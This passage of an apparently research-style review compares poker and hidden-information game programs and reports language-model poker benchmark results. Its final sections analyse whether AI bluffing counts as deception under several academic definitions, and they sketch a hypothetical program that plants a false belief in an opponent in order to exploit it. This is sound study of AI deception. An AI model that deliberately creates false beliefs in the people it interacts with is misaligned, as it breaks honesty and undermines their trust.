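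Libratus also improved overnight during the match. Carnegie Mellon University explained in December 2017 that one of the program's modules studied the opponents' bet sizes to find possible gaps in its prepared strategy. Libratus didn't look for mistakes in the opponents' play because, according to Sandholm, a program that learns to exploit an opponent's habits becomes exploitable itself if the opponent changes them. The specialists could therefore influence which gaps Libratus repaired, but they couldn't trick it by faking a weakness.

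DeepStack and Libratus faced different people under different conditions, so DeepStack's larger winnings don't show that it is the stronger program. Libratus has the better record against elite players. It also beat Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 63 mbb/g. Baby Tartanian8 had beaten Slumbot by 36 mbb/g.

Moravčík and colleagues say they didn't rely on matches between programs because in limit hold'em, where researchers can calculate exploitability exactly, they saw no relationship between it and the results of such matches. This is a fair reason if the aim is to measure how close DeepStack came to equilibrium. But it applies equally to matches against people, so DeepStack's win over the professionals isn't good evidence of low exploitability either.

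The objection about earlier programs still applies to the DeepStack of 2016, and the later copy's loss to Slumbot strengthens it slightly. The objection is much weaker against the design, because Supremus and ReBeL also use values that depend on both players' ranges, and both beat Slumbot.

### A public opponent for programs and language models

Few researchers can afford to hire professionals for weeks. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) instead offers a program, GTO Wizard AI, that anyone can play against over the internet, with AIVAT built in. The program belongs to a company that sells training tools to poker players. It learned by playing hundreds of millions of games against itself and calculates its strategy during play. In 2022, it beat Slumbot by 194 mbb/g over 150,000 games.

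Provost and colleagues used it to test general language models, which were trained on a lot of text about poker but not specifically to play it. Each model played 5,000 games with the usual blinds and stacks. At every decision, it received a written account of the game so far and replied with an action and its reasons. It had no calculator or other tools. The researchers also tested some very simple strategies for comparison.

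| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −160 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −178 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −301 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −414 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −600 |
| Always fold | −646 |
| GPT-4o | −649 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 |
| Always check or call | −2,411 |
| Choose at random | −2,849 |
| Always go all-in | −3,806 |

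The differences among the top three are too small to rank them. GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as a player who folds every hand would have, while GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost about a quarter as much as that player. Always folding loses less than the usual 750 mbb/g here because GTO Wizard AI sometimes folds first.

Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for two of the same suit, or the reverse. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 held a four with two more fours on the table, but reasoned as if it had a king and a queen and no pair.

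In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) tried to reduce such errors by giving the models expert advice. Their software reads the cards and the betting and finds the relevant entries in a library written by experienced players. The library covers about 60 patterns of betting and 23 classes of hand, and includes tables of which hands to play before the flop. It also gives each hand a budget for betting and calling. A middling pair, for example, may be worth one or two calls but not three. The software offers the model a short list of reasonable actions, and the model chooses one.

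The next table gives the results against GTO Wizard AI in mbb/g, with standard errors for the versions that used PokerSkill. In the last row, the software takes the first action on its list.

| Model | Without PokerSkill | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high reasoning | −132 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 | −87 ± 64 |
| No language model | – | −132 ± 19 |

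The rules alone did as well as the best unaided model, so much of the improvement comes from the experts who wrote them. GPT-5.5 with the rules did 75 mbb/g better than the rules alone, a difference of more than two and a half standard errors. For the two Claude models, the difference could easily be due to chance. Li, Wang and Huang note that all three models lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did. This doesn't show that they would beat Slumbot, since a player can do better than a rival against one opponent and still lose to the rival. The tests took place in April and May 2026, so the results apply only to the models available then.

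### Mistakes that an equilibrium opponent doesn't punish

A player can score well against GTO Wizard AI and still be very exploitable. Provost and colleagues distinguish between the mistake of taking an action that an equilibrium strategy would never take with that hand and the mistake of taking a suitable action too often or too rarely. Only the first kind loses money against an opponent who plays a fixed equilibrium strategy.

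In the one-bet game with a 0.3 probability of the strong hand, the equilibrium opponent calls half the time. A bettor wins 0.45 on average against this opponent whether they never bluff, bluff with every weak hand, or bluff at the equilibrium rate, so all three would earn the same rating in a match. An opponent who learned their habits would hold the bettor who never bluffs to 0.30 and the one who bluffs with every weak hand to −0.10.

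The language models probably have many weaknesses of this kind. When an opponent raises before the flop, GPT-5.3 re-raises only with its very best hands and calls with almost everything else, so an opponent who sees it re-raise can work out almost exactly which hands it could have. Provost and colleagues think the models base their play only on the hand they hold, without accounting for how they would play the other hands they could have.

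### Winning without changing anyone's mind

Two equilibrium players would break even over a long match, so DeepStack's profit must have come from mistakes by the professionals. The results don't show whether those mistakes came from false beliefs, such as being fooled by DeepStack's bluffs.

A false belief may not cost a player any money. In the one-bet game, an opponent who is convinced that the bettor never bluffs will fold to every bet, but an equilibrium bettor gains nothing from this on average. An opponent with accurate beliefs folds to half of all bluffs, so a successful bluff isn't evidence of a false belief.

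A player with accurate beliefs can also lose money by misjudging the price of calling. If the bettor has the strong hand 90% of the time and bets every hand, the opponent should always fold. If the opponent knows the 90% figure but miscalculates and calls, the bettor wins an average of 1.7 instead of 1.

Moravčík and colleagues published the complete history of every game, so anyone can check how often each professional folded. To find out why they folded, a researcher would have had to ask them during play how likely DeepStack was to be bluffing, then compare their answers with DeepStack's actual range.

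## Strong programs that do without belief-conditioned values

DeepStack won with a value function that takes both players' ranges as inputs, but several later programs play at or above the level of the best humans in their own games without one. The value of a position still depends on what the players could believe, so each of these programs has to account for those beliefs in another way.

They also differ from DeepStack in game, computing power and training. A win at Stratego shows that strong play is possible without belief-conditioned values, but it can't show how much such values would have helped or hurt. The closest comparison is with a program that plays the same game as DeepStack.

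### Letting the opponent choose how to continue

Brown, Sandholm and Amos built a hold'em program called Modicum, which also looks only a few actions ahead. At the edge of its lookahead, it lets the opponent choose from a short list of strategies for the rest of the game. Each strategy, or continuation, has its own value for every situation. The opponent can't see Modicum's cards, so they must make the same choice in all situations that look the same to them. CFR treats this choice like any other action.

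In the one-bet game, suppose the bettor's lookahead stops right after a bet, and the opponent can choose between two continuations:

| Continuation | Strong hand wins | Weak hand wins |
|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1 | 1 |
| Always call | 2 | −1 |

These four numbers don't depend on anyone's beliefs. If the bettor has the strong hand with probability 0.3 and bluffs with a fraction $\beta$ of the weak hands, the bettor wins an average of $0.3 + 0.7\beta$ if the opponent picks the first continuation and $0.6 - 0.7\beta$ if they pick the second. The opponent picks whichever average is lower, so the bettor does best where the two are equal, which gives the equilibrium bluffing rate, $\beta = 3/14$.

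The method depends on having the right continuations in the list. If the only one is the equilibrium response of calling half the time, every bluffing rate wins 0.45 and the lookahead can't choose between them. Adding "always fold" doesn't help, because bluffing with every weak hand still appears to win 0.45. A real opponent could always call, and the bettor would then lose 0.10.

Brown, Sandholm and Amos proved that the lookahead can recover an equilibrium strategy if the list contains every opposing strategy worth considering and the values assume that the program plays an equilibrium after the lookahead. If the lookahead starts partway through a game, the program also needs limits on the opponent's values, as DeepStack does. No program could store such a list for hold'em, but even a short list gives the opponent many strategies, because the opponent chooses a continuation separately at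 each decision point at the edge of the lookahead. With ten continuations and 100 decision points, there are 10^100 combinations.

Modicum's developers first computed a coarse strategy for the whole game. For the second betting round, they used four continuations: this strategy and three versions of it, one that folds more often, one that calls more often and one that raises more often. For the first round, they built a list of ten continuations by repeatedly solving the lookahead, finding a strong response to the result and adding that response to the list. From the third round on, Modicum calculates to the end of the game.

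"Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games" reports a test of how the number of continuations on the list affected exploitability in a shortened form of hold'em that ends after the flop betting. One player bet three quarters of the pot, a size missing from the prepared strategy. With one continuation, the lookahead's reply was more exploitable than rounding the bet to a size the strategy included. With more, it was less exploitable, and with 16 it did nearly as well as if the prepared strategy had included the bet.

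In full hold'em, Modicum played two earlier competition winners. The table gives its winnings in mbb/g, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared strategy only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Lookahead with one continuation | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Lookahead with several continuations | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Against Baby Tartanian8, most of the improvement came from looking ahead at all, and the choice of continuations added another 16 mbb/g. The choice may be worth more than that, because both opponents play fixed strategies and don't search for weaknesses.

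Modicum took 700 core hours to prepare, compared with more than a million for DeepStack, and it plays on an ordinary four-core processor. Brown, Sandholm and Amos give two reasons for the difference. DeepStack's training values require finding an equilibrium for each pair of ranges, while Modicum's require only the results of various strategies against one fixed strategy. They estimate that finding an equilibrium in a large game takes about 1,000 times as much computation as finding a best response. Modicum also looks up its values once per lookahead, whereas DeepStack must call its network again whenever CFR changes the ranges.

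### The case for ranges in poker

Brown, Sandholm and Amos also list advantages of DeepStack's approach. Modicum needs a reasonable strategy for the whole game before it can start, because its values describe how well other strategies do against that one. A function of ranges covers every strategy a player might use, so they suggest it might suit a program that learns from scratch. Brown and other colleagues later built ReBeL, which learns from scratch using such a function.

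A value function that takes ranges as input can be made more accurate without slowing the lookahead, unless the network has to grow. With Modicum's method, the lookahead needs more computation for each continuation strategy added.

DeepStack's network also has the advantage of returning values for all hands in a single call. When the lookahead ends at the turn card, the two players can hold more than a million pairs of hands. A function that values actual positions has to value each pair separately unless the program groups hands or samples them, and Modicum does both.

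The match results also support using ranges, but only indirectly. Supremus beat Slumbot by 176 mbb/g and ReBeL beat it by 45, while Modicum beat it by 11. Supremus and ReBeL used much more powerful hardware during play, and Supremus also considered more bet sizes, so the difference can't be credited to the value function alone. Belief-conditioned values are therefore a good choice when a program can list every hand and the team has enough computing power, but a program can beat strong opponents without them.

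### Calculating the function instead of learning it

*Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Burch and Lisý, 2023) presents SePoT, a method that combines the two approaches. It starts with a policy network, which takes what a player can see and returns a probability for each action. The network learns from self-play through Regularized Nash Dynamics (RNaD), which discourages abrupt changes in strategy. DeepMind had used RNaD to train DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego.

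SePoT trains a second network, the critic, on the same games. The critic takes both players' hidden information as input and estimates the result of each of several continuations, which are modified versions of the policy network's strategy. Training requires no search.

The critic's values don't depend on ranges, but a program can use them to calculate values that do. Let $u_k(h,h')$ be what the first player wins with hand $h$ against hand $h'$ if the opponent picks continuation $k$, and let it be zero for impossible pairs. With hand $h'$, the opponent picks the continuation that is worst for the first player's range as a whole:

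$$k^*(h') = \arg\min_k \sum_h r_1(h)\,u_k(h,h').$$

Apart from a scaling factor, the first player's hand is then worth

$$v_1(h) = \sum_{h'} r_2(h')\,u_{k^*(h')}(h,h').$$

(The formula that Kubíček, Burch and Lisý print instead takes the minimum separately for each of the first player's hands. That would let the opponent respond to cards they can't see.)

The result is a function of both ranges, like DeepStack's. As we saw earlier, the value of a position is the lowest of many flat surfaces, one for each strategy the opponent could follow. A list of continuations stores a few of these surfaces, while DeepStack's network learns the shape that all of them make together. Programs like Modicum therefore take ranges into account without a learned function of them. Kubíček, Burch and Lisý add that their critic could produce training examples for a network like DeepStack's, each with a short calculation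 instead of a full solution, but they didn't try this.

SePoT played against programs that used a policy network alone, after each had trained for three days. It searched only when at most 25,000 or 100,000 lines of play remained. In Battleships on a five-by-five grid, it won an average of 0.35 to 0.37 points per game. Search had room to improve on the policy network, which chose a sensible target just over 40% of the time in one position where only five squares made sense. In Goofspiel with 13 cards in random order, the gain was only about 0.01 points, since most positions were too large to search. In Leduc hold'em, search didn't make the strategy any less exploitable than the policy network's.

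Continuations deal with what happens after the lookahead, but a program also needs protection against what the opponent may have done before it. In 2026, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm tested several forms of this protection using continuation values in seven-card Goofspiel and a small version of Liar's Dice, with both players able to choose a continuation. They judged each method by its result against whichever other method beat it most heavily.

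Assuming a range for the opponent worked well in Goofspiel and poorly in Liar's Dice. The version of the auxiliary game that maximizes the smallest improvement had the opposite results. DeepStack's version did well in both games once the opponent occasionally had to play on with every hand, in proportion to an estimated range. A program that replaces DeepStack's value function can therefore still benefit from DeepStack's auxiliary game. All the methods tested used continuation values, so the results don't show how values like DeepStack's would have compared.

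### When there are too many hands to list

A hold'em player can have 1,326 different hands, so a program can easily store a probability for each. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces at the start, and there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements. No network could take a probability for each arrangement as input, and no solver could work through them all to produce training examples.

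Methods that reason from public information need more computation as the number of things a player might be hiding grows. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) identify this as the methods' basic limit in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Grouping similar hands helps, as DeepStack's buckets do, but someone has to decide which hands are similar, and usually has to examine them all first.

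*Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, by Kubíček and Lisý (2025), describes LAMIR, a program that learns the groups itself. It plays many games and trains a network that replaces all the hands a player might hold at a public state with a few representatives. Other networks predict which representatives and rewards follow from each pair of actions, so LAMIR can look ahead without knowing the rules. It then re-solves its strategy at each decision much as DeepStack does, with a range over the representatives and limits on the opponent's values. Both players choose a continuation at the edge of the lookahead.

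Kubíček and Lisý tested LAMIR against a policy network trained with RNaD for the same number of games. They used large versions of Goofspiel, where some public states are consistent with more than 10^18 situations. LAMIR grouped hands either by the actions they allowed or by how a policy network would play them.

| Cards in Goofspiel | Win rate, grouped by legal actions | Win rate, grouped by strategy |
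|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 62% |
| 13 | 61% | 58% |
| 15 | 80% | 62% |

SePoT had won only 52% in the 13-card game, because it could rarely search. The table also shows how much the results depend on the choice of groups, and neither choice was better in every case.

Grouping can also merge hands that a player could previously tell apart, as if the player had forgotten something. CFR's guarantee then no longer holds in general, though it does for some games, including Goofspiel. LAMIR also can't model chance events properly, so it isn't suited to hold'em, where new cards arrive in every round.

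### Searching without common knowledge

Fog of War chess is a version of chess in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces could move to. There is no check or checkmate, and a player wins by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, the first program to play the game better than the best humans.

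In Fog of War chess, a player's observations often leave about a million possible positions, and can leave a billion. DeepStack's approach would need the much larger set of positions that common knowledge doesn't rule out, including many that one or both players can rule out privately. This set can contain 10^18 positions, compared with at most 1.6 million pairs of hands in hold'em. Zhang and Sandholm give an example of two quite different positions, each after two moves by both sides, that are in the same set only through nine levels of "I think that you think".

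Obscuro cuts this chain short. It keeps a list of all positions that fit its own observations, and on each turn adds a random sample of a few hundred to the tree left over from its last search. It then removes a position if it knows that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled it out. The remaining tree still contains positions that Obscuro has ruled out but that could affect how the opponent plays. This lets Obscuro plan a bluff, which it would have no reason to do if it assumed the opponent could see everything.

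The shortcut isn't always sound, because a position that Obscuro removes can affect the best decision, but Zhang and Sandholm argue that the shortcut usually works in practice. Obscuro runs a version of CFR within the tree while adding new moves where they seem most relevant.

At the end of each branch, Obscuro uses a value from Stockfish, an ordinary chess program that assumes both players can see the whole board. Fixed values made the search useless in the rock-paper-scissors example, but Obscuro's tree includes later moves by both players, who must act on what they can see. The search can therefore account for a bluff that works within the tree, but not for the benefit of misleading the opponent beyond it. Zhang and Sandholm suggest that a choice of continuations could reduce this problem.

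Obscuro scored 85% in 1,000 games against the best earlier program and won 97 of 100 games against people of varying strength. It then beat the top-ranked player on the most popular site for the game by 16 to 4. In all the games against people, each player had three minutes plus two extra seconds per move. This is the usual pace for the game, but it leaves people little time to work out what the opponent knows.

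The developers also removed parts of Obscuro to see what each contributed. When they replaced Stockfish's evaluation with a crude one based on material and visible squares, the full version scored 82% against the weakened one. The weakened version still scored 55% against the earlier program. Good values therefore mattered a great deal, even though they ignored beliefs, but the new search was enough to beat the earlier program without them.

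### Sampling the hidden pieces

Stratego has too much hidden information even for Obscuro's method of listing possible positions. Ataraxos, a program by Sokota and colleagues, uses several networks. One arranges the pieces before the game, and another chooses moves and predicts who will win. Both learned through self-play, with large updates early in training and smaller ones later. A separate belief network then learned, from games between copies of the finished program, to guess the opponent's hidden pieces.

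On each turn, Ataraxos uses the belief network to generate plausible arrangements of the enemy pieces, so it never needs a list of all the possible ones. For each move it is considering, it plays out the game from these samples for up to 40 moves, with the move network acting for both sides, and averages the predicted results. It then shifts its move probabilities by a limited amount towards the moves that did best.

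The belief network learned from games against Ataraxos, so it estimates what an opponent who played like Ataraxos would have. Its guesses could be wrong against a person with unusual habits. Sokota and colleagues used Elo ratings to measure how much this part of the program mattered. A 100-point Elo lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64%.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 |
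| Search with the learned belief network | 2218 |
| Search that assumes the opponent moved at random | 2148 |
| Search free to stray from the move network | 1733 |

Better guesses about the hidden pieces seem to have added about 70 points, although the confidence intervals for those two versions overlap slightly. In the last row, the search relied too much on details of how the move network plays, which didn't carry over to other opponents. The limit on each shift therefore also protects Ataraxos when an opponent behaves differently than in its samples.

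Over three weeks, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing four and losing one. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt, so he could have kept exploiting any weakness he found. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against visitors. DeepNash lost nine of 28 games at the 2023 championship. Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 to train, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million.

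Ataraxos does not explicitly represent what the opponent believes about Ataraxos's pieces, but it behaves as if those beliefs matter. Players reported that its pieces were harder to identify from their movements than a human player's. They also said that it used some familiar bluffs less often than people do and used others that people consider too risky. These are impressions rather than measurements, but self-play plausibly explains them. Each copy of the program faced another that was learning to interpret its moves, so an arrangement or habit that revealed too much would have lost games. A program can therefore learn to conceal information without calculating the value of changing the opponent's beliefs.

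### Self-play alone

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for an online game that uses neither search nor a separate belief network. In Generals.io, two players expand their territory on a grid and try to capture each other's base. Each sees only the area around their own land and both sides' total land and troops. The program is a single network trained for seven days on four graphics processors. It played against its current self and learned only from wins and losses. Lisý and Schmid had both worked on DeepStack.

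During two months on the public site, the program came first in all ten weekly rankings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Each turn lasts half a second, so some of its advantage may come from speed and precision rather than better judgement about hidden information.

The network receives a record of what it has seen and of how the opponent's totals have changed, but no probabilities for where the enemy general might be. Straka and colleagues looked for signs that it had learned to estimate the general's location anyway by examining its attention heads, which determine how much weight each area of the board receives. Most had no clear meaning, but one seemed to follow the hidden general. After the two sides had met but before the general was visible, this head gave the most weight to the correct three-by-three block of squares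 on 32% of turns, and to that block or one next to it on 79%. Random guesses would have been right 1.6% and 12% of the time.

The researchers point out that this doesn't prove the network uses the estimate to choose its moves. The estimate also covers only where the opponent's general is. They didn't test whether the network tracks where the opponent thinks the program's own general is, which is the belief a feint would need to change.

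## Whether a bluff is deception: testing definitions on DeepStack

People who fold to DeepStack's bluffs lose pots they could have won. Researchers would disagree about whether this is deception, mainly because they define the word differently. The one-bet game has a bluff simple enough to check against each definition. DeepStack is the bettor and has the strong hand 30% of the time. In this example, it has the weak hand and bets anyway, as it does with 3/14 of its weak hands. The opponent folds a middling hand that would have won.

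### Definitions that count the bluff

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than the truth. The definition doesn't require the system to want anyone to believe something false, because it is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs or goals. The false beliefs only have to result from what the system's training rewards, not from coincidence.

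One of their examples is Pluribus, a poker program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University that learned by playing against copies of itself for eight days. Synced (2019) reports that it then played about 10,000 games against professionals, five at a time, and won an average of 48 mbb/g, with a standard error of 25. In the game that Park and colleagues describe, Pluribus didn't have the best hand but made a large bet of the kind that usually means a strong one, and the other players folded. (They call the game two-player poker, but Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6-player poker* makes clear that Pluribus played at tables of six.)

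DeepStack's bluff fits the definition in the same way. The opponent misjudges the hand and folds, and DeepStack wins the pot. This is not an accident, because DeepStack's strategy includes such bets.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also titled *AI Deception*, borrow their definition from research on animal signals, which classifies a signal by its effects rather than the sender's intentions. A signal is deceptive if the receiver's response benefits or could benefit the sender, the response is reasonable given what the receiver believes, and that belief differs from the sender's. DeepStack's bluff meets all three conditions. The opponent's fold gives DeepStack the pot, folding is an optimal response when the probability of a strong hand is 2/3, and DeepStack has the information that its hand is weak. The survey lists poker bluffs among its examples.

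However, these conditions also cover bets that are not bluffs. Suppose DeepStack bets the strong hand and the opponent calls. DeepStack wins an extra 1, calling is also optimal at 2/3, and the opponent is less sure of the hand than DeepStack is. Chen and colleagues list further signs that distinguish deception from error, such as a signal that recurs in similar situations and becomes more likely when the gain is larger. A bet with the strong hand shows those signs too.

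In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) avoids this problem by defining an action as deceptive if another available action would have left the opponent's beliefs closer to the truth. Betting the weak hand is deceptive because it raised the opponent's probability of a strong hand to 2/3, while a check would have lowered it to 0, the correct value. With the strong hand, betting is the more informative choice, so it isn't deceptive.

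Sobel defines a bluff as a deceptive action that the player would not take if the opponent knew the truth. DeepStack's bet fits this definition, because an opponent who could see the weak hand would call and DeepStack would lose 1. The bet isn't a lie, since bets have no agreed literal meaning. Sobel adds that in a two-player zero-sum game, a player with private information who mixes actions in equilibrium is nearly always bluffing.

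### Being wrong about a hand or about a strategy

The main argument against calling the bluff deception is that an opponent who knew DeepStack's strategy would correctly expect one bet in three to be a bluff. Jason Les, one of the professionals who played Pluribus, described something close to this. He called the program a "monster bluffer" and, as Synced reports, said that players know "it's very likely it could be bluffing". A player who knows how likely a bluff is can still fold the better hand.

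In *Towards a Theory of Deception*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2005) define deception as choosing actions that lead someone to a mistaken inference and then taking advantage of it. Under their definition, a player who perfectly understands the other's strategy can't be deceived, because that player makes no mistaken inferences. They illustrate deception with a fairy tale by the Brothers Grimm. Seven young goats have learned to recognize a wolf by its rough voice and black feet. They tell the wolf this through the door, and it comes back with a soft voice and whitened feet. The goats let it in because they don't consider that it now knows their tests.

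Sobel works through one of their numerical examples, a zero-sum game that two players play twice. The table gives the row player's winnings in each round.

| Row player's choice | Column player chooses left | Column player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 3 |
| Down | 0 | 7 |

Half of the row players are simple and always choose up. The others are rational and, in the equilibrium that Ettinger and Jehiel found, choose up in the first round and down in the second. The column player knows that simple players always choose up and that rational players choose up half the time. But the column player doesn't know that the rational players' choice depends on the round, and so, after seeing up in the first round, raises the probability of a simple opponent from 1/2 to 2/3. This is a mistake, because both kinds of player choose up in the first round.

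The column player now expects up again with probability 5/6 and chooses right, so a rational opponent wins 7 by choosing down. If the column player had left the probability at 1/2, they would have expected up with probability 3/4 and chosen left, and the opponent would have won nothing by choosing down.

This mistake is about the strategy, and knowing the strategy better would remove it. Real opponents make such mistakes even when their interests are completely opposed. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational*, gives the example of the fake army the Allies placed in the Thames Estuary before D-Day in 1944. In equilibrium, an enemy should ignore a message that costs its sender almost nothing, but the Germans defended Calais too heavily and the Allies landed in Normandy.

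DeepStack's bluff can work without a mistake of this kind. An opponent who folds at 2/3 could avoid the loss only by seeing the card. Whether that opponent has a "false belief" depends on whether the belief is about the hand or the strategy. Sobel's definition concerns the hand. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, whom Sobel cites, apply the term to the strategy and regard false beliefs as incompatible with equilibrium.

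*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an essay on signals, examines the same disagreement using fireflies. A firefly enters an area that contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and otherwise nothing. Mates flash to attract it, and predators have learned to imitate the flash. A firefly that doesn't know about the imitation takes every flash for a mate. Once the species has adapted, it takes a flash to mean a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. When a predator flashes, the firefly's estimate of the danger then rises from 1/6 to 1/3, which is closer to the truth. The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis conclude that the flash is no longer deceptive.

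This reasoning doesn't show that DeepStack's bluffs aren't deceptive. Even if the opponent knows exactly how often DeepStack bluffs, a bluff lowers the probability they give to the weak hand it actually holds from 0.7 to 1/3. Knowing the strategy makes the opponent's beliefs accurate on average across all bets, but a bluff can still mislead them in a particular game.

Park and colleagues' definition of deception requires false beliefs to be systematic, so whether DeepStack's bluffing qualifies depends on which hands we count. Every bluff misleads the opponent about the hand, so bluffing is systematic deception if we count only the bluffs. It is not if we judge the strategy as a whole, because the opponent's belief that DeepStack has a strong hand falls on average across all its weak hands, including those it checks.

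Another common defence, that the rules allow bluffing and everyone at the table knows it, has more to do with whether bluffing is wrong than with whether it is deception. *The Moral Poker Face*, a philosophy paper, treats bluffing as a type of deception but accepts it in poker. It argues that in everyday life, people don't all know that bluffing is part of the game.

### Whether DeepStack intends to deceive

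*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) starts from a stricter philosophical definition, in which deceiving means intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share. It then defines belief and intention in terms of behaviour. An agent believes something if it acts as though it knew it was true and would have acted differently if it had known it was false. An agent intends an effect if it acted to bring that effect about, so it would have acted differently if the effect had been certain anyway.

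Ward and colleagues' main example is a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and either defends its position or retreats. The enemy sees this choice, but not the army's strength, and wants to attack only a weak army. A weak army would prefer to retreat, but cares more about not being attacked. In one equilibrium, the army always defends, and the enemy attacks only if it sees a retreat. When the army is weak, it defends only to prevent an attack, and the enemy acts as though the army were strong. Ward and colleagues count this as deception, although the enemy may know that one defending army in ten is weak.

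The one-bet game looks much the same if DeepStack has the strong hand 90% of the time. It bets every hand, and the opponent always folds. By the behavioural test, the opponent believes that DeepStack is strong, and is wrong whenever DeepStack has the weak hand.

The test is harder to apply when DeepStack has a strong hand only 30% of the time, because the equilibrium opponent then calls half the time. An opponent who knew DeepStack's hand would never call if it was strong and always call if it was weak. The equilibrium opponent's overall strategy matches neither, so by that standard the opponent believes neither that DeepStack is strong nor that it is weak.

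We could instead judge each response separately, so that a fold shows the opponent believes DeepStack has the strong hand. But a call would then show the opponent believes DeepStack has the weak hand, and DeepStack would count as deceiving anyone who called when it bet with the strong hand. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that treating beliefs as all-or-nothing may measure deception less precisely than a continuous scale would.

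A weak hand gains value in DeepStack's value function when DeepStack's range looks strong, but that gain doesn't establish the missing intention. Similarly, a homeowner may stand to profit from an insured fire without planning to start one.

Evidence of an intention would have to come from how DeepStack uses the values to choose actions. In the one-bet game, CFR bluffs more when the simulated opponent calls less than half the time, and less when the opponent calls more than half the time. So DeepStack bluffs because the simulated opponent sometimes folds, which comes close to meeting Ward and colleagues' test for intending to influence a decision.

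An aim to cause a false belief is harder to find. CFR settles on a bluffing rate at which the simulated opponent's beliefs are correct, the weak hand gains nothing on average by bluffing, and the profit goes to the strong hand.

*Bayesian Poker* (2013) distinguishes between tactical and strategic purposes for bluffing. Most human bluffs have a tactical purpose, such as driving out a player with a better hand. The strategic purpose, which the paper takes from von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is to keep opponents uncertain. Noam Brown gives a strategic reason for Pluribus's bluffs in Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, explaining that if the program bet only its good hands, opponents would know to fold. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) describes such bluffs as a by-product of optimal play, not psychological manipulation.

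"By-product" is a little too weak a term for these bluffs, since DeepStack wouldn't bluff if its simulated opponent never folded. The better argument against an intention to deceive is that DeepStack has no way to prefer that the real opponent's beliefs be false. Its ranges don't represent what anyone at the table thinks, so it would bluff exactly as often against someone who had secretly seen its cards.

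This argument has a limit. A salesperson who recites a misleading script without thinking about the customer still misleads them, and we might say that the scriptwriter intended it. Similarly, we could trace DeepStack's bluff back to the calculation that produced it, where the simulated opponent's folds did matter. DeepStack then comes much closer to meeting Ward and colleagues' conditions. If only the real opponent at the table counts, DeepStack fails their test of intention.

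Descriptions of what a program did can't settle whether its bluff was deception. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the paper on DeepNash, describes the program chasing an enemy piece with a low-ranked scout while "pretending" that the scout is its highest-ranked piece. The opponent sends a spy to capture the supposed high-ranking piece and loses the spy. The paper describes the effect well, but the moves alone don't show that DeepNash represented what its opponent believed.

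*Poker Arena* (2026), a test of language models, has the same difficulty. It counts a bet after the flop as an attempted bluff if the model's expected share of the pot is below 35%, but a deliberate bluff and a careless bet can look the same in a record of actions. So a judge also reads the model's stated reasoning and rates whether the bluff was intentional. Chen and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not amount to genuine intention. DeepStack doesn't explain its bets, but anyone with the program can inspect its calculation.

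### Adding an estimate of the opponent's beliefs

Suppose a program also estimated what a particular opponent believes. If it estimated that the opponent expected no bluffs, it could bet every weak hand. Its play would then depend, as DeepStack's never does, on a real person's mistaken view of its strategy. But the program might not have caused the mistake it was exploiting.

To cause such a mistake on purpose, the program would also need to predict how its actions change the opponent's beliefs and how those beliefs change the opponent's play. In the one-bet game, it could stop bluffing for a while against an opponent who calls half the time and still win 0.45 per game on average. If the opponent concluded that it never bluffs and began to fold to every bet, the program could then bet every hand and win 1 per game until the opponent noticed.

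The table compares this trap with DeepStack's ordinary bluff.

| Definition | DeepStack's bluff | The planned trap |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Deception if each bluff counts separately | Deception |
| Chen and colleagues | Deception | Deception |
| Sobel | Deception | Deception |
| Ward and colleagues | Depends on how we judge belief and whose decision counts | Deception |
| Ettinger and Jehiel | Not deception | Deception |

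The trap is deception under all five definitions, because the program chooses its early bets to create a false belief and later profits from it. The definitions differ on DeepStack's bluff, which can win the pot even against an opponent who understands the strategy perfectly. DeepStack's value function estimates what hands are worth given what each player could believe, and a program that planned such traps could use the same estimates. It would also have to estimate a real opponent's beliefs and predict how they change, and DeepStack does neither.

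## Experiments with agents that estimate or shift an opponent's beliefs

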